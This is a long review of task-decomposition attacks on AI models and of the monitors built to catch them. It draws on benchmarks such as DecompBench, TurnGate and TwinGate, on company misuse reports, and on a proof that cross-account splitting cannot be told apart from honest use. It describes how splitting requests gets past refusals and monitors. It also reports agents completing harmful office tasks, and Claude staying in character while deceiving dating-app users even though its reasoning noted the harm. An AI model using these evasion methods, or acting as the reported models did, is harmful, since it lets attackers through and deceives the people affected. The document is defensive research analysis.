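Detection weakened when the attacker adapted to the monitor. In those tests, when the monitor was set to catch 90% of harmful users, more than four in five of the users it flagged were innocent. The paper calls this figure a false positive rate, but it appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, because it always equals one minus the precision. The paper does not give the share of innocent users who would lose access, which a provider would need to know before using the monitor.

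*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports better results with newer models as monitors. The monitors read conversations between a user and an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as email and databases. On tasks that the user had split up, Google's Gemma 4 had an AUC of 0.90 when it saw one message at a time and 0.96 when it saw the whole conversation so far. Each conversation contained all the parts of a task, whereas the separate requests in BSD can be in different conversations. A language model wrote all the conversations, and the benchmark did not measure how well the monitors resist deliberate evasion.

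Despite its high AUC, the monitor was poor at detecting when a conversation became harmful. When it read whole conversations, it flagged 96% of the harmful ones and at most 10% of the harmless ones. But it raised its first alarm during the harmful stretch in at most 17% of cases, and nearly all the rest came earlier. An early alarm does stop an attack, but it is based on steps that an innocent user might also take.

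A 10% false alarm rate would be too high for a rule that blocks users. Such a rule would flag 100,000 of every million harmless conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's newer filters flagged 500 requests per million. The comparison is rough because Pramod and colleagues used harmless conversations designed to match the harmful ones, and ordinary traffic should set off fewer alarms.

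### Agents that carry out the work

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can act as well as answer. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built DecompBench, a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated workplace on harmful tasks such as tampering with audit records or stealing data. They gave seven agents each of 253 tasks twice, once as a single instruction and once as a series of separate requests, each shown to the agent without the earlier ones.

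A task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as a success only if the agent achieved everything the task required.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Success, whole task | Success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
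| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten of the tasks when given them whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of them when they were split into pieces. The success figures are fairly reliable because three-quarters of the checks used fixed rules to examine the workplace's systems afterwards. A language model judged the rest, at least in part, and its verdicts matched a human's on 91% of a sample.

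Models refuse split tasks far less often than the separate requests in BSD, and the subject may explain much of the difference. A question that helps with hazardous biology is usually still about biology, and a cautious model can refuse it because of the topic. Changing a record in a database is routine, and only its purpose makes it harmful. Three safety filters labelled about 97% of the separate office requests harmless, which supports this explanation.

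GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest models from their companies in this test, refused more split tasks than GPT-5 did and completed fewer. Refusals account for only part of the drop in completed tasks, so not all of it is progress in safety. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, success fell by 16 percentage points while refusals rose by less than 8. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' work and attribute the failures to overthinking. If they are right, the newer agents were often just worse at these tasks rather than safer, and a later version may not be. The researchers ran each of these larger models only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

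Qwen3-Coder-30B's results suggest that splitting a task also makes it easier. The model attempted most of the tasks when given them whole and completed 15.7%, but it completed twice as many when they were split. The other six agents failed the whole tasks mainly because they refused them, though smaller steps probably helped them too.

DecompBench does not measure uplift the way BSD does. Its weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered not to refuse, failed every whole task, but the researchers did not try it on the separate requests. Some of those requests were simple, and the weak model might have completed a fair number of them without help from GPT-5 or Claude.

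*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the difficult security exercises alone and between 36.7% and 40.0% with GPT-5.2's help, although the software around the model also differed between the two tests. So a stronger model can still help a lot with tasks that are too hard for an open one. The researchers also tested a monitor that judged activity from different accounts together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately and had the same false-alarm rate.

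## Reported misuse spread over ordinary-looking requests

Benchmarks show that splitting a task often gets it past a model's refusals, but they don't show whether criminals or spies do this. Most of the public evidence that some of them do comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. The best-known report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that gave Claude separate, innocent-seeming tasks and used the results to break into organisations' computer systems.

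### The espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

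The operators built software around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. The software broke each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of the model. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies had no information about the malicious purpose.

The operators also claimed, as a cover story, to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing a client's defences. The full report calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude's help, while Anthropic's shorter accompanying account mentions the splitting before the story. Neither estimates how much each contributed, but the operators would have had little need for a story if the jobs had looked entirely harmless. The campaign seems to have been partly a decomposition attack and partly an ordinary jailbreak.

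Other details in the report make it unlikely that every job looked innocent. Claude kept track of the intrusions over several days, sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, and wrote up the results for later use. A security tester may need to show a client which records an intruder could reach, but has no obvious reason to rank them that way. Claude probably had enough information to refuse the sorting job, even if it could not have recognised the earlier jobs as harmful.

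Anthropic estimates from the volume, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. The percentage depends on how one measures work. In one example, Claude spent up to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent up to 20 minutes reviewing the results, only about 5% of the total time, but decided what to steal.

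That percentage does not measure uplift either, because a group with state funding could have hired people to do much of the same work. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. Claude added labour and speed, which a search engine could not have supplied. It also exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to spend time checking its results.

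The attack's persistence eventually led to its detection. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The shorter account originally said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. The correct rate is still far too fast for a person typing, so the mistake does not undermine the claim that the software ran largely by itself.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word on the two claims they would most want to dispute, the attribution to China and the degree of autonomy. The report does not give its evidence for blaming China, or list internet addresses or other traces that outside investigators could check against their own records. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present Claude as powerful, since it argued that defenders need the same abilities. But a company gains little from announcing that spies misused its product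 for a successful break-in.

### Job applications and pieces of malware

Requests for help with job applications look much more ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to get remote jobs for people who did not exist. Their operators asked for résumés, cover letters and answers to interview questions. Once hired, they asked for help with the work. The methods matched a scheme that other companies had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine where the operators were.

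Most of these requests looked like ordinary requests for careers help, and ChatGPT could not tell from a résumé request that the applicant was fictitious. Refusing such requests would have hurt many honest job seekers. But the operators also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls and for using company systems from unauthorised countries. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), also reports requests for help making a company laptop appear to be somewhere it was not. There was a much stronger case for refusing these requests, because they were plainly about deceiving an employer.

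ChatGPT mainly saved the operators effort. A fluent writer could have tailored hundreds of cover letters to different vacancies, but more slowly, and a search engine could only have found samples. By June 2025 the operators were trying to automate the tailoring. OpenAI could not tell how many of the applications succeeded.

Neither report shows that the operators divided their requests to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. The operators were deceiving employers, and their requests were separate because applying for a job involves separate tasks, first a résumé, then a letter, then an interview.

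OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) provides better evidence of evasion. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT directly for malicious software, and it refused. The developer then obtained pieces of code that had legitimate uses. OpenAI believes the developer assembled them elsewhere, although it did not see this happen. The case closely resembles decomposition attacks studied in the laboratory.

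OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave this developer abilities that public sources could not. A service could meet that standard and still save criminals a great deal of time. The same report describes another group that used ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails and repair code, apparently to work more efficiently. A group of Korean-language accounts seemed to divide work differently, with each account used for a separate technical problem. This may have been an attempt at concealment, or the operators may have had different jobs.

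### The Las Vegas explosion

Police in Las Vegas found the questions while investigating a crime. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel, shooting himself just before the explosion. Early reports said seven people were injured, but The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, gives the later police figure of six.

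Sheriff Kevin McMahill said the following week that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. CBS News reported that he called this a "game changer" and said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT had given information already on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal acts. Tom's Hardware reported that some of the answers were crucial to the plan. Both accounts could be right, because Livelsberger may have needed information that was public but that he did not already know.

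Nobody appears to have published a comparison with how long the same research would have taken using a search engine, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT added. A reporter for the Las Vegas Review-Journal put the same questions to ChatGPT, but that could show only how it answered them, not whether it was better than the alternatives. Livelsberger's military background also makes him a poor example of what a novice could do with the answers.

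Several of the questions were about goods that people can buy legally, so a filter that refused each of them would have blocked many innocent customers. The questions were more alarming together than most of them were separately. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked them over about an hour, so a check on the whole conversation would have had a reasonable chance of detecting the pattern.

None of these accounts suggests that he split his questions to avoid a refusal. People usually research a project one question at a time, and someone planning an attack may do the same without thinking about filters. The police published a 78-page report on the attack in November 2025, but it gave few new details, according to Bussey (2025). The federal government had taken over the investigation and classified a manifesto found on Livelsberger's phone.

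### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave clearer evidence of deliberate splitting. A group in northern Yemen had used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

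Claude did work that the group would otherwise have needed software engineers to do, so it contributed much more than a search engine could. But the group already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The group test-fired a guided rocket and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong, so the test apparently failed. The group had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude, which it could keep using after Anthropic banned its accounts.

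In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotes and prepare tender documents, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic says these requests seemed "individually mundane". A request for a price is mundane, but the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Claude could have refused to write those without knowing about the other requests.

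The dating-app case fits the description better. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company told those users they were talking to humans. Anthropic says the company's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. The instructions told the characters never to admit they were automated, which was a clue, though a harmless game might have the same rule. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

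In some other cases, people divided the work for convenience. One espionage group had a lead agent assign jobs to many other agents so the jobs could run at the same time. Programmers organise legitimate work the same way, so splitting a task is weak evidence that someone is trying to hide something.

The 2026 report also strengthens the earlier claim that AI lets smaller groups carry out large intrusions. The group in the 2025 campaign was a poor example because it was well funded and built its own software. The later report describes one political activist who used AI against 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. For many of the report's cases, Anthropic also published addresses and domain names that other investigators can check.

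OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes a rare example of a general answer to a real bad actor. Someone who appeared to be connected with China's police asked ChatGPT to outline a system for monitoring what people said online. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words on storing and managing data, but didn't suggest how to collect it. Nobody reported what the user did with the answer, so its residual harm is unknown.

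GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes covert tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Four leading chatbots gave usable help with planning attacks, but the testers set off safeguards on all four and had to get round them, so at least some of their requests did not look ordinary.

### Which cases companies find

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which of those cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so counting them would not show how common any method is.

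Suppose 100 groups misuse a chatbot, and the careful ones are much harder to catch. These numbers are invented:

| Kind of group | Number | Share detected | Number detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Careful | 80 | 5% | 4 |

The company would find 14 groups, 10 of them careless. It might conclude that most offenders are careless, when four in five are not. It would be most likely to miss the groups whose requests looked entirely ordinary.

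The published cases suggest that something like this happens. Anthropic began one of its biology investigations after a filter blocked a request. It identified some Iranian propagandists partly because they kept naming their own institutions in conversations with Claude. A group that avoided both mistakes would have been harder to find, which may also explain why so many reported cases include at least one request that was suspicious by itself.

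Each company also sees only part of what a group does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that some groups use different AI models for different steps. In the biology case that began with a blocked request, an unauthorised service was passing scientists' questions to Claude, except for those it expected Claude to refuse, which it sent to a competitor's model. Anthropic's records alone would have made the scientists' work look less sensitive than it was.

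Once investigators know who a user is, they may make the opposite mistake and see ordinary requests as sinister, such as a spy's request to translate a letter. To tell whether a pattern of requests indicates misuse, a company would have to check how often innocent users produce the same pattern, but these reports seldom include that comparison.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Some had notable potential for misuse, but most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had selected the users for their links to these institutions.

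## Judging whole exchanges, conversations and accounts

A filter that reads an answer without the request may miss what the answer means. "The second one" is a harmless reply to a question about buses, but in the treasure hunt it could reveal the hiding place. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one filter for requests and another for answers. Further testing exposed weaknesses in this design, and in January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement that reads the request and the answer together.

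### The exchange classifier

An *exchange classifier* judges the request first, then checks the answer in the context of that request, in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. Anthropic made one by training a small version of Claude on artificial conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the older pair of filters.

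Testers then looked for jailbreaks that would work on eight forbidden questions. The team counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older design (about 19 per million) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (about 9 per million).

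The rate roughly halved, but the counts are small. If the two systems had been equally weak, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifier. The time testers spent also suggests an improvement. Four methods worked on all eight questions against the older design, and testers reported needing 27 hours on average to find them. Only one method did so against the exchange classifier, and finding it took 100 hours.

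Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the team added a first classifier that needs less. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the more capable classifier. The first classifier can be overcautious because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI has described a similar arrangement for biology, in which the first classifier checks only whether the text is about biology.

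In the final version, a *linear probe* replaces the lightweight classifier. Like HiddenGuard, the probe uses the numbers the model computes as it writes. It multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the team estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

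Training the probe was difficult because each label covered a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous later. Ordinary training would lead the probe to score the shared paragraph as half dangerous. The team's method gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can score the opening low and raise its score when the dangerous content appears. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word is not enough to flag an answer.

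When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An even mix of the two did better on recorded jailbreaks than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The table compares all four designs, including the computation each uses relative to the older filters.

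| Design | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then better one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

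The cost saving is the clearest result. The evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is weaker. Testers found only one vulnerability in it, but a system with the older design's rate would have shown one or none over the same number of queries about 12% of the time. Nobody in the testing programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two designs. Experts outside the programme did find such methods against the version with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

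The improvement in false blocks is also smaller than the often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, which compares figures from two studies. In the newer study's comparison, the older design flagged 0.073% of real traffic. The final system flagged about a third less than that, but slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. These rates are averages over all users. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist may face more refusals than the average suggests.

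All of this testing concerned people trying to extract a forbidden answer. Against a decomposition attack, an exchange classifier may have nothing to flag.

### Following a conversation

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built a monitor that rereads all of a user's requests in a conversation each time a new one arrives. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, their own collection of tasks split into separate requests. The monitor ignores the model's replies, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider a serious limitation in *One Turn Too Late*. If two people ask the same questions, and one receives only general advice while the other receives every detail, a monitor that reads only the questions has to treat both conversations alike.

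Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, checks each draft reply against the whole conversation before the user receives it. It is meant to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful task. In the treasure hunt, suppose an adult tells a child that the prize is outdoors, then that it is under a tree, and then that the tree bears fruit. If the garden has only one fruit tree, the third reply reveals where the prize is, so TurnGate should allow the first two replies and block the third. Blocking sooner would refuse children who wanted only a hint, and blocking later wouldn't help because the child would already know the location.

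To train TurnGate, the team had an automated attacker hold conversations with a commercial model about chemistry and computer security. An automated judge, given the attacker's aim, marked the reply at which the attacker had enough information to achieve it. The team also generated harmless conversations that used similar technical language. Half of the resulting 16,000 conversations were harmful. The training rewarded TurnGate for blocking at the marked reply and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

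| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Requests only, Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 83.1% |
| Requests only, GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Requests and replies, GPT-5.2 without special training | 17.4% | 78.7% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% |

The two rows marked "requests only" use Chen and colleagues' method with different models and a rival team's data, so they may understate how well it works on the conversations it was designed for.

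TurnGate is much better than the others at catching harmful conversations, but reading the replies may not be the main reason. GPT-5.2 missed more harmful conversations when it read the replies than when it read only the requests, though it blocked fewer harmless ones. TurnGate's advantage could come largely from its training, and the main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained only on requests.

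TurnGate also blocked one harmless conversation in six, though the team had chosen those conversations to resemble harmful ones. In harmful conversations, it blocked exactly the right reply 41.4% of the time and blocked too early 40.9% of the time.

Specialised versions did better. One trained and tested only on chemistry blocked 2.6% of harmless conversations and missed 11.8% of harmful ones. The same version missed half of the harmful conversations about computer security. A provider could therefore train a monitor for each subject it worries about, but it would have weaker protection against harm it had not anticipated. Pramod and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can give a monitor a complete list of harmful aims.

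These tests used recorded conversations. When a simulated attacker could respond to TurnGate's decisions, it succeeded in 26% of cases with the fewest attempts allowed and in almost 68% with the most.

### Linking requests from separate sessions

A conversation monitor has no record of what the same person asked last week or from another account. One remedy is to search all recent traffic for requests that seem to belong together.

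Brown and colleagues do this for agents. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then turns the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they form one attack. Most requests never reach that last step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. In simulated traffic, the system caught attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that read each conversation separately. This advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is discouraging for a service with millions of users.

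Grouping questions by similarity can separate ones that serve the same project. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and the embeddings of those questions may be far apart because the subjects are different.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *TwinGate* with two embeddings for each request. One represents what the request literally asks. The other comes from a model they trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when their subjects differ, and to keep harmless requests away from them. TwinGate compares each new request with earlier ones from all users, without any information about who sent them. If the request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

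The test data came from a collection of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 harmless ones. On tasks absent from its training, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful ones while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues' method blocked more than 10% of harmless requests in the same test. TwinGate reduced the success rate of simulated attacks from 99% to 9%, and the rate was 18% when the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

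The 76% is generous because a task counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any one of its requests. In one test the first block came, on average, between the second and third requests, after the user had received one or two answers. The 0.2% limit on false blocks also allows up to 2,000 per million harmless requests, four times the share that Anthropic's final system flagged.

A more serious problem is the choice of harmless requests. They came from general collections of instructions, and a safety filter had already removed the suspicious ones, so few would have asked for the information an attacker seeks. The test therefore provides little evidence about honest specialists, who often need that information.

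In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small model to search a bank of earlier requests for those most likely to serve the same aim as a new request. A larger model then reads the new request with up to five of these and decides whether the aim is harmful. The team tested this method in August 2026 on 334 of Chen and colleagues' tasks, half of them harmful, after rewording the requests.

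With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the system recognised 76.5% of the harmful requests, and 91.2% of its alarms were correct. The tasks were split evenly between harmful and harmless. If the requests were too, the system wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. On a real service, harmful requests would be much rarer. If one in a thousand were harmful, about 99 in 100 alarms would be false at the same error rates.

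A better search might not help much, because the judge recognised only 77.5% of the harmful cases even when the researchers gave it five requests from the same task. Finding the right requests is also difficult. In a bank with 50,000 real user requests, the search's first result came from the right task 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% after the researchers added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each search. Harmful tasks were harder to match than harmless ones. Liao and colleagues warn that combining unrelated requests could cause false blocks. They propose using the system to choose cases for review and do not present it as a complete defence.

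### Three accounts and one record

Even a perfect search would not show whether answers given to different accounts reach the same person. Suppose three accounts ask about the treasure hunt, and the AI tells the first that the prize is outdoors, the second that it is under a tree, and the third that the tree bears fruit. If one child holds all three accounts, that child has the whole answer, but if the accounts belong to three rivals who refuse to share, each child has only one clue.

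Sun and colleagues proved in August 2026 that a service cannot tell whether one person or three are receiving its answers if its records are the same in both cases. In their version, accounts ask for pieces A, B and C. A rule that depends only on the record must make the same decisions in both cases. Adding randomness does not help, because the odds of each decision would also be the same.

A more capable model does not help either, because any summary, suspicion score or draft answer that the service computes from the record will be the same in both cases. Such tools can show that A, B and C are dangerous together, but not that anyone has combined them.

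The proof does not mean that a service can never stop the attack. It could refuse everyone who asks for C. The cost is that it also refuses the honest people who want C, and Sun and colleagues calculated how large that cost must be. If nothing in the record distinguishes an attacker's request from an honest one for the same piece, and each attacker gets one attempt, then the lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is

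1 − B ÷ D

or zero if B is larger than D. B is the number of honest requests the service is willing to block, and D is the smallest number it would have to block to stop every attack. Suppose that for each attack, 40 honest people ask for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. The service needs to withhold only one piece, so it should choose C, and D is 10. If it blocks requests for C half the time, it refuses five honest people on average and stops half the attacks.

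Recognising accounts can let a service stop attacks while blocking far fewer honest requests. If most honest requests for C come from accounts with a long history, the service can allow those and block requests for C from accounts it has never seen. In the team's data, an ideal defender who stopped every attack had to block 17.5% of the honest requests when each honest task came through a new account, but about 0.8% when the tasks came through stable, recognisable groups. The honest requests that were still blocked would be those from newcomers.

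To test real monitors, the team built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused to do whole. The tasks needed 365 separate pieces of code. The team also generated 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces and used automatic tests to check that the answers did the same job. A defence could block at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones.

None of the ten policies gave useful protection within those limits. Eight were realistic defences. Of the other two, one had no defence and one was told correctly which piece each request would supply. The table gives results for some of the policies on the main set of test tasks.

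| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping similar requests, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Judging each request with a summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Scoring words and phrases | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Perfect key to the pieces | 0% | 22.3% |

Five of the eight monitors distinguished requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic very well, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, so misunderstanding the requests does not fully explain the monitors' failure. But no policy within the limits reliably blocked attackers' requests more often than honest requests for the same pieces. With the perfect key, the defender could stop every attack only by refusing more than a fifth of the honest requests. A reference policy that also used information about who would receive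 the answers stopped every attack and blocked nobody else.

Bowen Sun led both this study and the work on TwinGate, so a rival's unfair test is unlikely to explain TwinGate's poor result. TwinGate's earlier low rate of false blocks was measured on traffic in which honest users seldom wanted the same things as attackers, whereas the later study added thousands of honest users who did.

How often that happens on a real service is unknown. On a separate set of tasks, with only one matched legitimate request for each attacker's request, judging requests alongside a summary of earlier ones reduced successful attacks to about 40%. The matched requests were also artificial, and all the tasks concerned computer security. The proof holds regardless of the subject, but its practical importance depends on how many honest people ask for the same pieces and how many accounts the service can link. The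 proof is also consistent with the successes of conversation monitors, because reading the whole conversation often reveals who received the answers.

### Identity checks, approved users and controlled outputs

To do better, a service needs evidence from outside its record of requests. Sun and colleagues list several possible sources, including reliable identity, payment, reputation and restrictions on what users can do with an output. They did not test any of these, and warn that all of them make the service harder to access and that users can evade them.

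Requiring every user to prove their identity would address the three-account problem most directly, because a service could then count three accounts in one name as one person. But some people have good reasons to ask questions anonymously, such as an employee who wants to know how to report an employer. Others have no accepted documents. The service would also have to protect records linking names to private questions, which a thief or a government might want.

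A service needs to know that the same person sent several requests, but it doesn't necessarily need that person's name. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could work like a library card with a number but no name, issued once to each person. This would protect users better than a passport check, but a long history of questions can still identify someone, much as combinations of ordinary details identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Someone would also have to issue the credentials and make sure that nobody got more than one.

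Checking users' names or cards would not reveal that two real people were sharing answers, or what a user had learned from another company's model. OpenAI has found that some malicious groups use several models. Charging for accounts or limiting requests would slow people down without identifying them. These measures would deter an amateur more than a state-funded espionage group, and charging would exclude some honest users who cannot pay.

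Keeping the records also raises privacy concerns. Liao and colleagues list consent, access and the length of storage among the problems a provider would have to solve before searching users' past sessions. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer features that draw on saved memories or earlier chats, so the technical step may be small. But a user who wants a chatbot to remember their allergies has not necessarily agreed to let it search their history for signs that they are planning harm. A provider can reduce the amount it stores. TwinGate merged similar entries and discarded those that had gone longest without a match, and it worked almost as well when it kept only one entry for every four requests it had received.

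The calculations about recognisable accounts show why approved access for professionals is useful. If most honest requests for a sensitive piece come from vetted laboratories, the service can answer them and be stricter with everyone else, with far fewer false blocks. OpenAI's programme for vetted biology organisations works on this principle. The people most likely to lose out are students, independent researchers and scientists at institutions that the company does not recognise. A right of appeal like the one IBBIS offers would help, but a committee that can review a few requests for data may struggle with thousands of applications to use a chatbot. The service would also still need to monitor approved accounts, because vetting an organisation gives little indication of what each employee will do.

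Investigators can use evidence that emerges too slowly for an automatic filter. As Brown and colleagues point out, Anthropic pieced together the 2025 espionage campaign from separate sessions. Reviewing activity afterwards also gives people time to check a suspicion before they close an account, so it should produce fewer false blocks. But the group behind the 2025 campaign had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic pieced it together.

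Another approach is to control what leaves the service. If a researcher wants to study a firm's pay, for example, the firm could run the calculation itself and release only a checked result, so that the researcher never has the salaries to combine with other information. An AI company can similarly run code or an agent's work in a closed environment with a restricted set of tools. This limits what a user can do with a piece even if the company has misjudged who the user is. It would frustrate programmers who need to run the code on their own machines, and it doesn't work for explanations, because the user has the information as soon as they read it.
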